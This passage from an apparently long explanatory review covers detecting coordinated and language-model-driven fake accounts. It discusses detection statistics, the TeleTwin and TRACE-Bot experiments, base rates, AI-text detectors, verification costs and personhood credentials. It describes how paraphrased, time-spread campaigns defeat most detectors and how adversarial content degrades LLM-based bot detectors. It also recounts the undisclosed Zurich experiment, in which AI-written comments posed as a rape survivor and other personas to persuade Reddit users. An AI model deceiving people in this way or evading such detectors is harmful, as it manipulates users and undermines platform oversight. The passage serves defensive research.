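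The same work shows why small groups are hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair a score of −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts. In an idealised model, their practical tests detect a coordinated group of k accounts among n if its average score exceeds the smaller of

√n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1))

For 50 accounts among 10,000, the required score is 2.04, which corresponds to a typical p-value (the geometric mean over the group's pairs) of about 0.05. For 200 accounts, the required score is 0.36, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.26, not far below the 0.37 for independent accounts. A test can therefore detect a larger group even when no pair in it looks suspicious. For the group of 50, no test is reliable below a score of about 0.47.

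Combining M kinds of action should lower these thresholds by a factor of √M if the signals are equally strong and independent. The gain was smaller in the real operations because different members took part in different actions, and most pairs of members could be tested on only one or two kinds.

Iannucci and colleagues also found that a dense cluster is poor evidence of an operation. Under the third definition in the table, detection was impossible in 51 cases according to their theory. A search still found a cluster significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but the median F1 was 0.00. These clusters consisted mostly of organic accounts, so a dense cluster may be only a community of users with the same interests and habits.

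### What language models change

A language model can word each account's posts differently, which defeats any method that searches for identical text. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 of the fox8 accounts, which used ChatGPT on Twitter, with the same number of genuine accounts. It reports that the fox8 accounts may look normal individually, but post and interact in very similar ways as a group.

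In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested which signals of coordination survive, using data from Telegram, a messaging service where public channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 channels published in English and Russian between March and August 2025. A fifth of the messages were about the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Because nobody knows for certain which real channels coordinate, the researchers created campaigns and added them to copies of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

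Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, each in the style of a real one. A channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and usually four that promoted an invented story. The researchers designed 20 versions of the campaign, which differed in wording, timing, links and size, and generated each version three times. They then ran five detectors, each of which looks for one sign of coordination: identical text, shared links, posts in the same two-minute intervals, similar words or similar meaning. The detector for similar meaning uses a language model that maps English and Russian sentences into the same space, so it can match a post with its translation.

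Four of the detectors count the matching posts c_ij between two channels and divide that count by √(n_i n_j), where n_i and n_j are the channels' total posts. Without this division, large news channels look coordinated because they cover the same events. Two channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches score 0.05, while two with 140 posts each and 40 matches score 0.29. A channel's final score is the sum of its five highest scores with other channels.

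The table gives the AUC for campaigns of ten channels in the real data:

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
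| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Vague claims, paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Paraphrasing doesn't hide a campaign's timing or shared links, but the operator can hide those too. When a campaign spread out its posts and dropped the link, the first three detectors did no better than guessing. Comparing posts by meaning still identified every campaign that promoted its story four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

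The detector did much worse with quiet campaigns. Even with an AUC of 0.87, about 25 of some 195 organic channels rank above a typical campaign channel, enough to fill the top of the list. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, one from the quiet paraphrased campaign and fewer than one from the campaign in the last row. To catch eight of the ten channels in the last-row campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6 per cent of organic channels, or about 32.

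Even these results may be too favourable. The same language model wrote the cover posts for all campaign channels in response to the same day's headlines, so the posts may resemble one another, and the detector may have partly recognised this shared style. The researchers did not run a campaign with cover posts and no invented story, which would have shown how much the style contributed. Their channels were also only two weeks old, while real operators often use older accounts.

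TeleTwin is a simulated copy of part of this network. Language-model agents based on 100 real channels read and forward posts, while real messages from 20 official and state-run channels supply the news. The simulation reacted to the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran in June without being instructed to. Its daily number of posts on the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, posting volume rose 2.2-fold in the simulation and 10.6-fold in reality.

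Every detector failed in the simulated copy. Similarity of meaning had identified the paraphrased campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC in the simulation was about 0.6. The detectors failed mainly because the organic agents sounded alike, though the campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation. With no campaign present, the median coordination score of an organic channel was 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data. A detector that fails in a simulation may therefore work on a real platform, and the reverse can also happen if the simulated users are too varied. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could come to resemble their simulation as more genuine users let language models write their posts.

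TeleTwin did not test whether the campaign channels forwarded the same posts. That overlap may be harder to hide, because an operator who wants to promote one post needs many accounts to act on it. In the simulated election described earlier, campaign agents' re-shares overlapped more than twice as much as those of organic agents, though nobody had told the campaign agents to hide the overlap. An operator could use different accounts for each post, but would then need far more accounts.

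### Fans, activists and breaking news

A co-action network can show that accounts do not act independently, but the reason may be innocent. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections consisted of 404 accounts that had all tweeted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which sent President Trump a message about gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but their owners had presumably chosen to use the app. News sites cause similar false alarms when their share buttons produce the same text for every reader.

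Coordinated accounts can score like humans on bot checks, so these checks are not conclusive. In two of the three cases that Pacheco and colleagues examined, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* treats coordination and authenticity as separate properties, since activists can be coordinated and authentic, while one person with a single fake account is inauthentic and uncoordinated. It reports that researchers have had much more success in detecting coordination than in determining whether it is authentic.

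Comparing suspected accounts with organic accounts that discuss the same subject removes overlap that any interested user would show. Iannucci and colleagues cite work by Pantè and colleagues (2025) on earlier claims that different states' influence operations had coordinated with each other. The statistical evidence for this coordination disappeared once the researchers included organic accounts for comparison. However, activists who organise a joint protest will still stand out from people who merely follow the topic.

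Another remedy is to choose actions that have few innocent explanations. Thousands of people may share a popular video, but strangers rarely take turns using one account name. This reduces false alarms but misses every operation that avoids the chosen action.

Investigators can also look for signs of deception after they have found a cluster. The TikTok study did this with 68 accounts that promoted political messages. The accounts posted identical content at nearly the same times and used synthetic voices, and 21 had automatically generated names. Each sign is weak evidence on its own (an ordinary user may never change a default name, for example), but together they make it unlikely that the accounts were a fan club.

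Some researchers measure propaganda in the posts as well as coordination. This may help find harmful campaigns, but it doesn't establish whether the accounts are genuine, since real activists can write propaganda and fake accounts can repeat accurate statements.

False alarms are also more common in some communities than in others. In the quiet TeleTwin campaign, the detector based on meaning wrongly flagged 30 per cent of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector based on similar words, tested during the war, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but in both cases the channels most at risk were those that relay the same sources. A platform that removed accounts on this basis would unintentionally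 punish some political groups far more than others.

Detection also becomes harder when a campaign succeeds, because the people it persuades begin to resemble its members. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let organic agents in the simulation follow campaign channels, 15 organic channels in each of two runs restated the invented story in their own posts. In each run, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 organic channels, including 11 of these 15. Similarity alone cannot separate a campaign's source from its audience, but account histories and the direction in which the story spread might.

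### Measuring how far coordinated accounts spread posts

Finding a coordinated group does not show that it had any effect. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measure how much such accounts contribute to the spread of posts. For each post they reconstruct a tree of who retweeted it from whom. They count the ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated account, and compare this number with the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the tree:

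ρ = influence achieved / greatest influence possible

If coordinated accounts passed a post to 5 ordinary accounts but could have reached 50 from the best positions, ρ is 0.1.

In 4,116 such trees from the 2019 British general election, ρ was high mainly in small trees with few coordinated accounts, and it settled at about 0.1 in larger ones. The original author often has the best position in a tree, so accounts that only amplify other people's posts will usually score low. The researchers labelled accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1 per cent, a cut-off that would label some accounts as coordinated in any election. Many of the labelled accounts may have been ordinary campaigners.

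State-backed operations that Twitter had identified did better. Di Marco and colleagues simulated how a message would spread through the retweet network if it started from an operation's accounts, and if it started from an equal number of accounts in the network's densest core. Each account that received the message had one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a 30 per cent probability of success. Most of the Iranian operations, along with those from Ecuador and Cuba, reached at least as many accounts as the core did. Operations from Russia, China and Thailand generally reached fewer. The number of accounts in an operation did not explain the difference, since its correlation with relative reach was weak (0.14) and not significant.

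These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, not how many people read the posts or changed their minds. The placement may partly reflect how researchers collected the data, because they gathered each network around an operation and the topics it discussed. In the United Arab Emirates network, 37 per cent of accounts belong to the operation and have the message before it starts to spread. Neither measure includes the effect of likes and retweets on a platform's ranking. Coordinated accounts can raise a post in other people's feeds without appearing between those people and the author in any tree of retweets.

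## Detecting individual accounts from text and behaviour

A co-action network can reveal only accounts that share enough actions with others. Detectors that assess one account at a time don't need this overlap. They use up to four kinds of evidence: the profile (name, description, creation date, follower counts), the text of the posts, the sequence of actions, and the account's connections to other users. A program turns each kind into numbers. A classifier then learns from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" how much weight to give each number. It outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform decides what score is high enough to act on.

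### How TRACE-Bot reaches a score

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for accounts that use language models. The detector processes evidence in two channels. The text channel receives the words in the profile, such as the name, description and location, but not the posts. GPT-2, an early language model, converts these words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style, and the detector averages the lists.

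The behaviour channel receives three sets of numbers:

- **Profile data**, such as the numbers of followers, likes and tweets.
- **The action sequence.** The program writes O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, in order of time, and compresses the resulting string. A repetitive string such as OOROOROOR shrinks more than an irregular one, so the compressed size shows how monotonous the account's behaviour is.
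- **AI-text scores.** Two existing programs, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each tweet. The channel receives the average, spread, highest and lowest of these scores, and the share of tweets that score above a threshold.

The program rescales these numbers so that large counts don't swamp small ones. A neural network combines the two channels and produces one value for "human" (h) and one for "bot" (b). The final score is

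P(bot) = eᵇ / (eʰ + eᵇ)

If b exceeds h by 5.3, the score is 0.995. One account with this score had the display name "BTC Hope", a random-looking username, a description full of fashionable hashtags, and few followers for the number of accounts it followed.

### What the 98.46 per cent measures

TRACE-Bot reached its highest accuracy, 98.46 per cent, on the Fox8-23 dataset, which contains 1,140 human accounts and the 1,140 accounts of the fox8 network, which used ChatGPT on Twitter in 2023. Wang and colleagues used 60 per cent of the accounts for training, 20 per cent for adjusting the system and the remaining 456 for testing. The reported figures correspond to catching 225 of the 228 bots and wrongly flagging 4 of the 228 humans.

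The researchers compared TRACE-Bot with 11 other systems, including rule-based programs, classifiers of action sequences and methods that analyse connections. The best of the 11, CACL, reached 98.03 per cent, making only two more errors than TRACE-Bot. On a second dataset, BotSim-24, TRACE-Bot scored 97.5 per cent and CACL 97.0 per cent, again a difference of about two accounts. These margins are too small to show which system is better.

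Wang and colleagues credit the combination of evidence, but their own tests with parts of it removed don't support this:

| Evidence used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Action sequence only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. In Fox8-23, this result may have little to do with language models. The human accounts come from four older collections, made between about 2017 and 2019, and the profile data include each account's creation date, so a classifier could score well by learning which accounts are newer. A test without the creation date would show how much this matters.

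The random split is another reason for caution. The fox8 accounts belonged to one network and promoted the same kinds of website, so a detector trained on some of them and tested on the rest only has to recognise more of the same network. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of 215 papers from 2019 to 2024. Several of those papers report more than 98 per cent accuracy. The review attributes some of these results to possible overlap between training and test data, such as shared retweet networks or simultaneous bursts of activity, which lets a model learn the peculiarities of a dataset.

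A stricter test would use networks that appeared after the training data was collected. Xiong and colleagues also want more evidence from platforms other than X and from languages other than English, with separate error rates for each language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested TRACE-Bot on scripted bots or on other languages. A good test would also include many real users who post often and repetitively, such as football fans or customer-service staff, because a detector is most likely to mistake them for bots.

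### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the accounts in Fox8-23 are bots, but the share on a real platform is usually much smaller. Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of fake accounts and clears 98 per cent of real ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, it correctly flags 980 of them but also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 real accounts. Only about one in three of its 2,960 flags is correct.

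In general, if π is the base rate, s the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of real accounts it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With the same detector and 100,000 accounts, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes caught | Real accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
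| 10% | 9,800 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes a given platform. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots, but that figure includes harmless automation, such as weather services. The share of accounts that use a language model to deceive people is probably much lower.

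High accuracy can hide a detector's failures, as it did with the simulated bans described earlier. If 1 per cent of accounts are bots, a program that never flags any account is 99 per cent accurate. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, 2026) reports a milder example, in which a detector based on a language model classified 81 per cent of accounts in an older dataset correctly but caught only 46 per cent of the bots.

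TRACE-Bot's test was also too small to measure false alarms precisely. The detector wrongly flagged four of 228 humans, or 1.8 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.4 per cent. If 1 per cent of accounts are fake, between a fifth and two-thirds of its flags would be right. For nine flags in ten to be right at that base rate, a detector that catches 98 per cent of fakes could wrongly flag only about one real account in 900. To show that a detector is this reliable, researchers would need to test it on roughly 2,700 real accounts without an error.

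A platform can reduce false alarms by acting only on higher scores, but it will then miss more fakes. It can also have a reviewer check flagged accounts before it acts. A detector whose flags are right one time in three is quite useful for this, since a reviewer who checks flagged accounts will find fakes 33 times as often as one who checks accounts at random. The same detector would be unacceptable for suspending accounts automatically, because two in three of the suspended accounts would be genuine.

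### Bots designed to look human

The second dataset in the TRACE-Bot test comes from *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which simulated six news forums on Reddit. It combined the records of 1,907 real users with 1,000 GPT-4o mini bots instructed to spread disinformation about two wars and US politics. The researchers gave the bots human-looking activity statistics and used the model to select which posts to answer.

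(Wang and colleagues list these numbers the wrong way round, with 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans. If the labels in their test were also reversed, its 9 false alarms were really missed bots.)

Qiao and colleagues tested 11 detectors on BotSim-24 and on five older datasets. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of detector on the datasets that record connections between accounts:

| Dataset | Profile numbers | Text, with or without profile | Connections included |
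|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Twibot-20 | 85.7% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| MGTAB-22 | 90.1% | 84.8% | 92.1% |
| Twibot-22 | 76.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| BotSim-24 | 77.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |

Text was of little use against the new bots. A detector that used text alone scored 50.8 per cent. A program that labelled every account human would have come close to the 67.6 per cent in the table, because 66 per cent of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human.

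Qiao and colleagues conclude that methods which work on traditional bots perform poorly on those driven by language models. The profile and text methods did do worse on BotSim-24 than on most of the older datasets, but the best method that used connections did better on it than on Twibot-20. The researchers also trained each detector afresh on every dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a detector trained on old bots performs on new ones.

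*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) used a language model to alter the posts and connections of bots in Twibot-20 to make them harder to detect. The accuracy of two existing detectors fell by 10.9 and 7.7 per cent on average, while a group of detectors based on language models lost 2.3 per cent. But Orenstein (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reduced the accuracy of detectors based on language models by up to 48 per cent with content designed to mislead them. A defence that combined several models kept its accuracy at 86 per cent under strong attacks.

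### AI-written text in short posts

A detector of AI-written text could in principle work on any account, whatever its profile. Programs such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need no training on labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate how predictable a text's words are, because machines tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Each word is weak evidence, so these programs need many words to produce a reliable score.

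*SPADE* (2026) tests how text length affects detection by shortening longer texts. At 75 tokens (words or parts of words, about 300 characters in English), Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SPADE, which is trained on examples, reached 0.98. But these texts were excerpts, and social media posts are often even shorter.

Posts also vary more in style and language than essays do. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that most earlier tests used longer English prose, and that a detector trained on posts from one platform may not work well on another. Text from models trained to imitate social media posts is also much harder to detect. Detectors need a language model that works in the post's language, but English isn't always the easiest. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three detectors caught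 on average 72 per cent of AI-written texts in Ukrainian, 75 per cent in English and 82 per cent in Hungarian. The results also depended on which model wrote the text, and on noise and failed translations.

The most realistic of these tests is in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). They collected 73,521 messages by real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each message, a language model used the user's earlier posts to write a reply to the same discussion in that user's style. The real messages averaged 156 characters and the imitations 136.

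The three detectors that needed no training had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.68. A detector trained on an earlier collection of social media posts reached 0.70, and the best one trained on the new data reached 0.97. On tweets from the fox8 dataset, however, the new detectors' AUC fell to about 0.72. Their training data came from other platforms and from models other than ChatGPT, so they lost most of their advantage on these tweets. They still outperformed the untrained detectors, which scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

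A detector can make up for weak evidence in each post by averaging over many posts. If the scores of human and AI-written posts follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors in different posts are independent, the AUC for n posts is

AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 for one post becomes 0.97 for ten. Even Fast-DetectGPT's 0.54 would become 0.89 after 131 posts, the average number per fox8 account. This helps to explain how TRACE-Bot could classify 82 per cent of accounts correctly from tweets alone. The real gain is smaller, because the errors aren't independent. If a person writes in a way that resembles AI text, for example because they write formally in a second language, more posts will only make the detector more confident in its mistake.

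### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Ordinary users have even less information than a detector, since they usually see an account for only a few seconds. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2017 study, done before modern language models, in which people recognised fewer than 24 per cent of a group of sophisticated spam bots.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on people who didn't know they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Before some comments were written, another model read the earlier posts of the person receiving the reply and guessed their age, gender, location and politics. The forum's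 moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March, and they made it public in April.

The accounts operated for months without the community exposing them, but Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said afterwards that the company had detected many of them. Reddit can see information that users can't, such as how an account logs in. The accounts weren't autonomous agents, as the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it.

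The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to be a subject, that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, and that people had come there to talk to other people. The invented identities made this worse, because users may have shared painful experiences with someone they believed had suffered the same. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that a study of this kind required users not to know. That doesn't explain why the researchers had to pose as a rape survivor. They could also have asked volunteers to join a forum in which some participants might be AI. Lee called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university's ethics committee issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

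### Adding evidence from groups

Coordination can reveal bot accounts whose individual posts look normal. When the Observatory on Social Media studied the fox8 botnet, the best AI-text classifiers of the time could not distinguish its accounts from human ones, but the accounts' coordination revealed them.

On the four older datasets in the table above, the best detector in the BotSim comparison that used connections between accounts was 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the best one that didn't. The gain was 12.4 points on BotSim-24, but the simulation exaggerates it because the human posts were recorded in advance. No human ever replied to a bot, so a detector could learn to recognise accounts that received no human replies. Human replies to bots were also rare in the real datasets that Qiao and colleagues checked, making up 0 to 15 per cent of connections, but they may become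 more common as bots become more convincing.

Xiong and colleagues report a larger gain on real data. Detectors that combined text, images, timing and connections improved the F1 score on Twibot-22 by up to nine percentage points. These comparisons mostly concern whom an account follows or answers, and they don't test combining an account score with a co-action network.

Such a combination could help most by reducing false alarms. In the example with 1,000 fakes among 100,000 accounts, the detector flagged 980 fakes and 1,980 real accounts. Suppose a co-action test catches 40 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real accounts. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first detector, both will flag 392 fakes and about 40 real accounts, so 91 per cent of the accounts flagged by both will be fake. However, requiring both flags would miss 608 of the 1,000 fakes.

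The calculation assumes that the two tests make different mistakes. A devoted fan who posts all day and shares everything their favourite band publishes may fail both tests. If the real accounts that fail the first test are ten times as likely as other real accounts to fail the second, about 396 of them will still be flagged, and only half of the flagged accounts will be bots.

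## Identity checks, costs and law

A fake account pays if the operator expects it to earn more before the platform removes it than it costs to create and run. Suppose it earns e a day, costs r a day to run, and faces a probability q of removal each day. It then lasts 1/q days on average, and it pays if

(e − r)/q > p/s + c

Here p is the price of one verification attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and c is any other cost of setting up the account. Identity checks raise p or lower s, faster detection raises q, and a platform that refuses to pay for fake engagement lowers e.

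### What a fake account costs

Most platforms verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and openly sell them to customers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to the accompanying *Science* paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, shown in the second column below.

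The rest of the table is a worked example that assumes an account earns one cent a day after running costs, nine in ten verifications succeed, and there are no other set-up costs.

| Country of the phone number | Price of a verification | Cost per working account | Profit after 10 days | Profit after 30 days | Profit after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.21 | $3.56 |
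| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.11 | −$0.01 | $0.19 | $3.54 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.29 | −$0.19 | $0.01 | $3.36 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.60 | −$3.50 | −$3.30 | $0.05 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.48 | −$5.38 | −$5.18 | −$1.83 |

An American account that lasts 30 days just breaks even. If the platform removes it after 10 days, the operator loses 19 cents. If verification cost as much as it does in Australia, the operator would lose money even if the platform took eleven months to remove the account.

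The cost of an account also depends on how often verification succeeds. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At 21 per cent, an American account would cost $1.24, assuming the operator pays for failed attempts, and would have to last 124 days. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which often carry data that platforms recognise. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

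One cent a day is an assumption, and some accounts earn far more. Michael Smith expected each of his music bots to earn about $3 a day, enough to recover the Japanese price in two days, ignoring subscription fees. More expensive verification therefore discourages mass abuse with small returns more than it does profitable fraud. A government that wants political influence may not need its accounts to earn anything.

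High verification prices in a country protect its users only if the accounts need a local number. Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account commenting on an American election was registered in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram show phone numbers, so an operator on those apps needs numbers from the target country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the increase to demand from influence operations, but the price data don't identify the buyers.

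By December 2025, X had begun to show each account's country of origin, which makes foreign accounts easier to notice. Many vendors in the index already sell ways to get around such labels.

### Phone numbers and documents

A phone check is meant to make an operator pay for every account separately, but one SIM card can serve several. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this saves. If a card costs K and serves m accounts, and each account has further costs of c, an account costs K/m + c instead of K + c. Using prices from 2013 and 2014 and five Google accounts per card, they find that a platform that assumes a separate phone number for each account overestimates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With current verification prices but the old card prices, the factor is 1.2 to 4.3 for the United States and Britain.

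In their model, a limit on accounts per number works better than a higher price. When cards cost 42 cents, an attacker pays $5.38 for 60 accounts, and a limit of three accounts per number raises this to $8.74. A person with one account pays nothing extra, though the limit may hurt families who share a number. Raising the price of single verification codes hurts only honest users in this example, because the attacker buys cards instead. Google says it limits accounts per phone number but doesn't publish the limit.

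The model covers one platform at a time, but vendors use the same SIM card for hundreds of platforms. They recover its cost on popular services such as Facebook and sell codes for the others at a profit. Governments can restrict this business directly. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and a Russian ban on registering accounts for third parties led vendors to suspend sales of Russian verifications by September. But vendors operating from Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

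A stricter check compares the face on a photographed identity document with a selfie or live video. This costs an operator more than a text message, but it isn't secure either. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that AI can produce a realistic selfie of an invented person holding a driving licence, and that sellers offer pictures of real people with their passports.

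Document checks also reveal a person's name and other details, even though the platform only needs to know that the person exists and has no other account. The platform has to keep some record of the first check to recognise someone who returns for a second account. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that one company serves over 60 per cent of the websites that verify visitors' ages in American states that require it. The company often collects face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

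### Credentials that prove a person is unique

Adler and colleagues propose "personhood credentials" to separate the proof that someone is a person from the question of who they are. A credential works in four steps:

1. A person gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that depends on something done offline, for example a passport.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then places one on their device.
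3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same each time this person visits it but is different on every other website.

If the person tries to open a second account, the website receives the same pseudonym and can refuse the request. It can also enforce a lasting ban. Neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the person's pseudonyms on different sites, even if they share their records.

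Puzzles such as CAPTCHAs rely on tasks that people do better than machines, but AI keeps getting better at them. Personhood credentials rely instead on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. They would help most where operators need huge numbers of identities. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. If each credential had allowed only one comment, the operators would have needed one for each comment.

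The limit is looser when a website accepts several issuers. If issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities, a person can have up to

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

identities on a site that accepts n issuers. A site that accepts five issuers, each with a limit of one, allows five accounts per person, so an operator with 1,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 200 people.

People who pass an identity check may be willing to rent out their accounts. The Idena network verified its members with tests they all had to take at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that outsiders paid members for access to their keys, and that by May 2022 only 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts. Each of these accounts may have had a real person behind it, but the number of accounts no longer measured the number of independent participants.

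Renting a credential still costs money. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people, at a median price of $25, for tasks that include getting past identity checks. If each of the 21 false answers in the close poll described earlier also required a credential rented at that price, the cost of changing the leader would rise from $1.05 to about $526. This would deter someone who wants the survey fees, but not a campaign that badly wants a good headline. Credentials might also rent for much less than $25 in poorer countries.

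Adler and colleagues would reduce renting by making credentials expire quickly or requiring holders to prove regularly that they still have them. A willing seller could presumably pass such a check and then give the credential back to the buyer. Other designs put something the seller values at risk, such as a secret the buyer could steal, but Porcelli notes that no current standard includes them.

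A credential also can't show who is typing, because its owner can verify an account and then let an AI agent run it. Adler and colleagues accept this because some people have good reasons to use an agent, and the system would still limit how many accounts each person can have.

### From proposals to working systems

World, a private project that scans people's irises, is the largest attempt to verify unique people. It says it has verified about 18 million. Apple and Cloudflare use Privacy Pass, which lets a device skip puzzles by presenting an anonymous token. The token shows that the device is genuine or that someone has solved a challenge, but a bot operator can buy many genuine devices.

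Porcelli's plan would use the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a national identity record. The issuer then signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them (a "blind signature"), so it can't recognise a token when someone uses it. The person's browser gives one token to each website it visits, which shows only that an approved issuer signed the token.

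The plan doesn't yet enforce its token limit. An issuer counts tokens by the pseudonym the wallet uses with it, but current specifications let people create several pseudonyms and delete old ones. Until wallets restrict this, someone who has used up their tokens can get more under a new pseudonym.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

Many people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may have particular trouble obtaining or keeping it. Porcelli's system would also exclude people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. Adler and colleagues reply that websites can make credentials optional, and that issuers could accept evidence other than government documents. But an optional credential is useful only if accounts that have one get some advantage, such as greater visibility,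 which would make posts by people without one less visible.

The mathematics behind a credential can stop a government from linking it to a post, but people who don't understand or trust the mathematics may keep quiet anyway. Websites can still track visitors by other means, such as their network address. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that rules requiring real identities endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. This protects them from exposure, but a hostile government can still refuse them a credential or, in Porcelli's system, revoke the identity record that the credential depends on.

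Having several issuers reduces the power of any one of them, since a person who distrusts the government could use a different one. But each additional issuer lets an operator obtain more identities. Adler and colleagues favour this compromise over a single worldwide credential, which would limit fake accounts most strictly but give one institution control over access to much of the internet.

A lasting ban also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrongly flagged person with only one credential could not open another account, as users can today. Many flags can be wrong when fake accounts are rare, so platforms that adopt credentials would need a good appeals process.

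Some of the proposal's authors worked for companies with an interest in it. Two of the three lead authors were at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World. The paper discloses this connection and says it does not endorse World. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, though the weaknesses they describe in phone and document checks also appear in independent work such as the Cambridge index.

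### Registering agents and their owners

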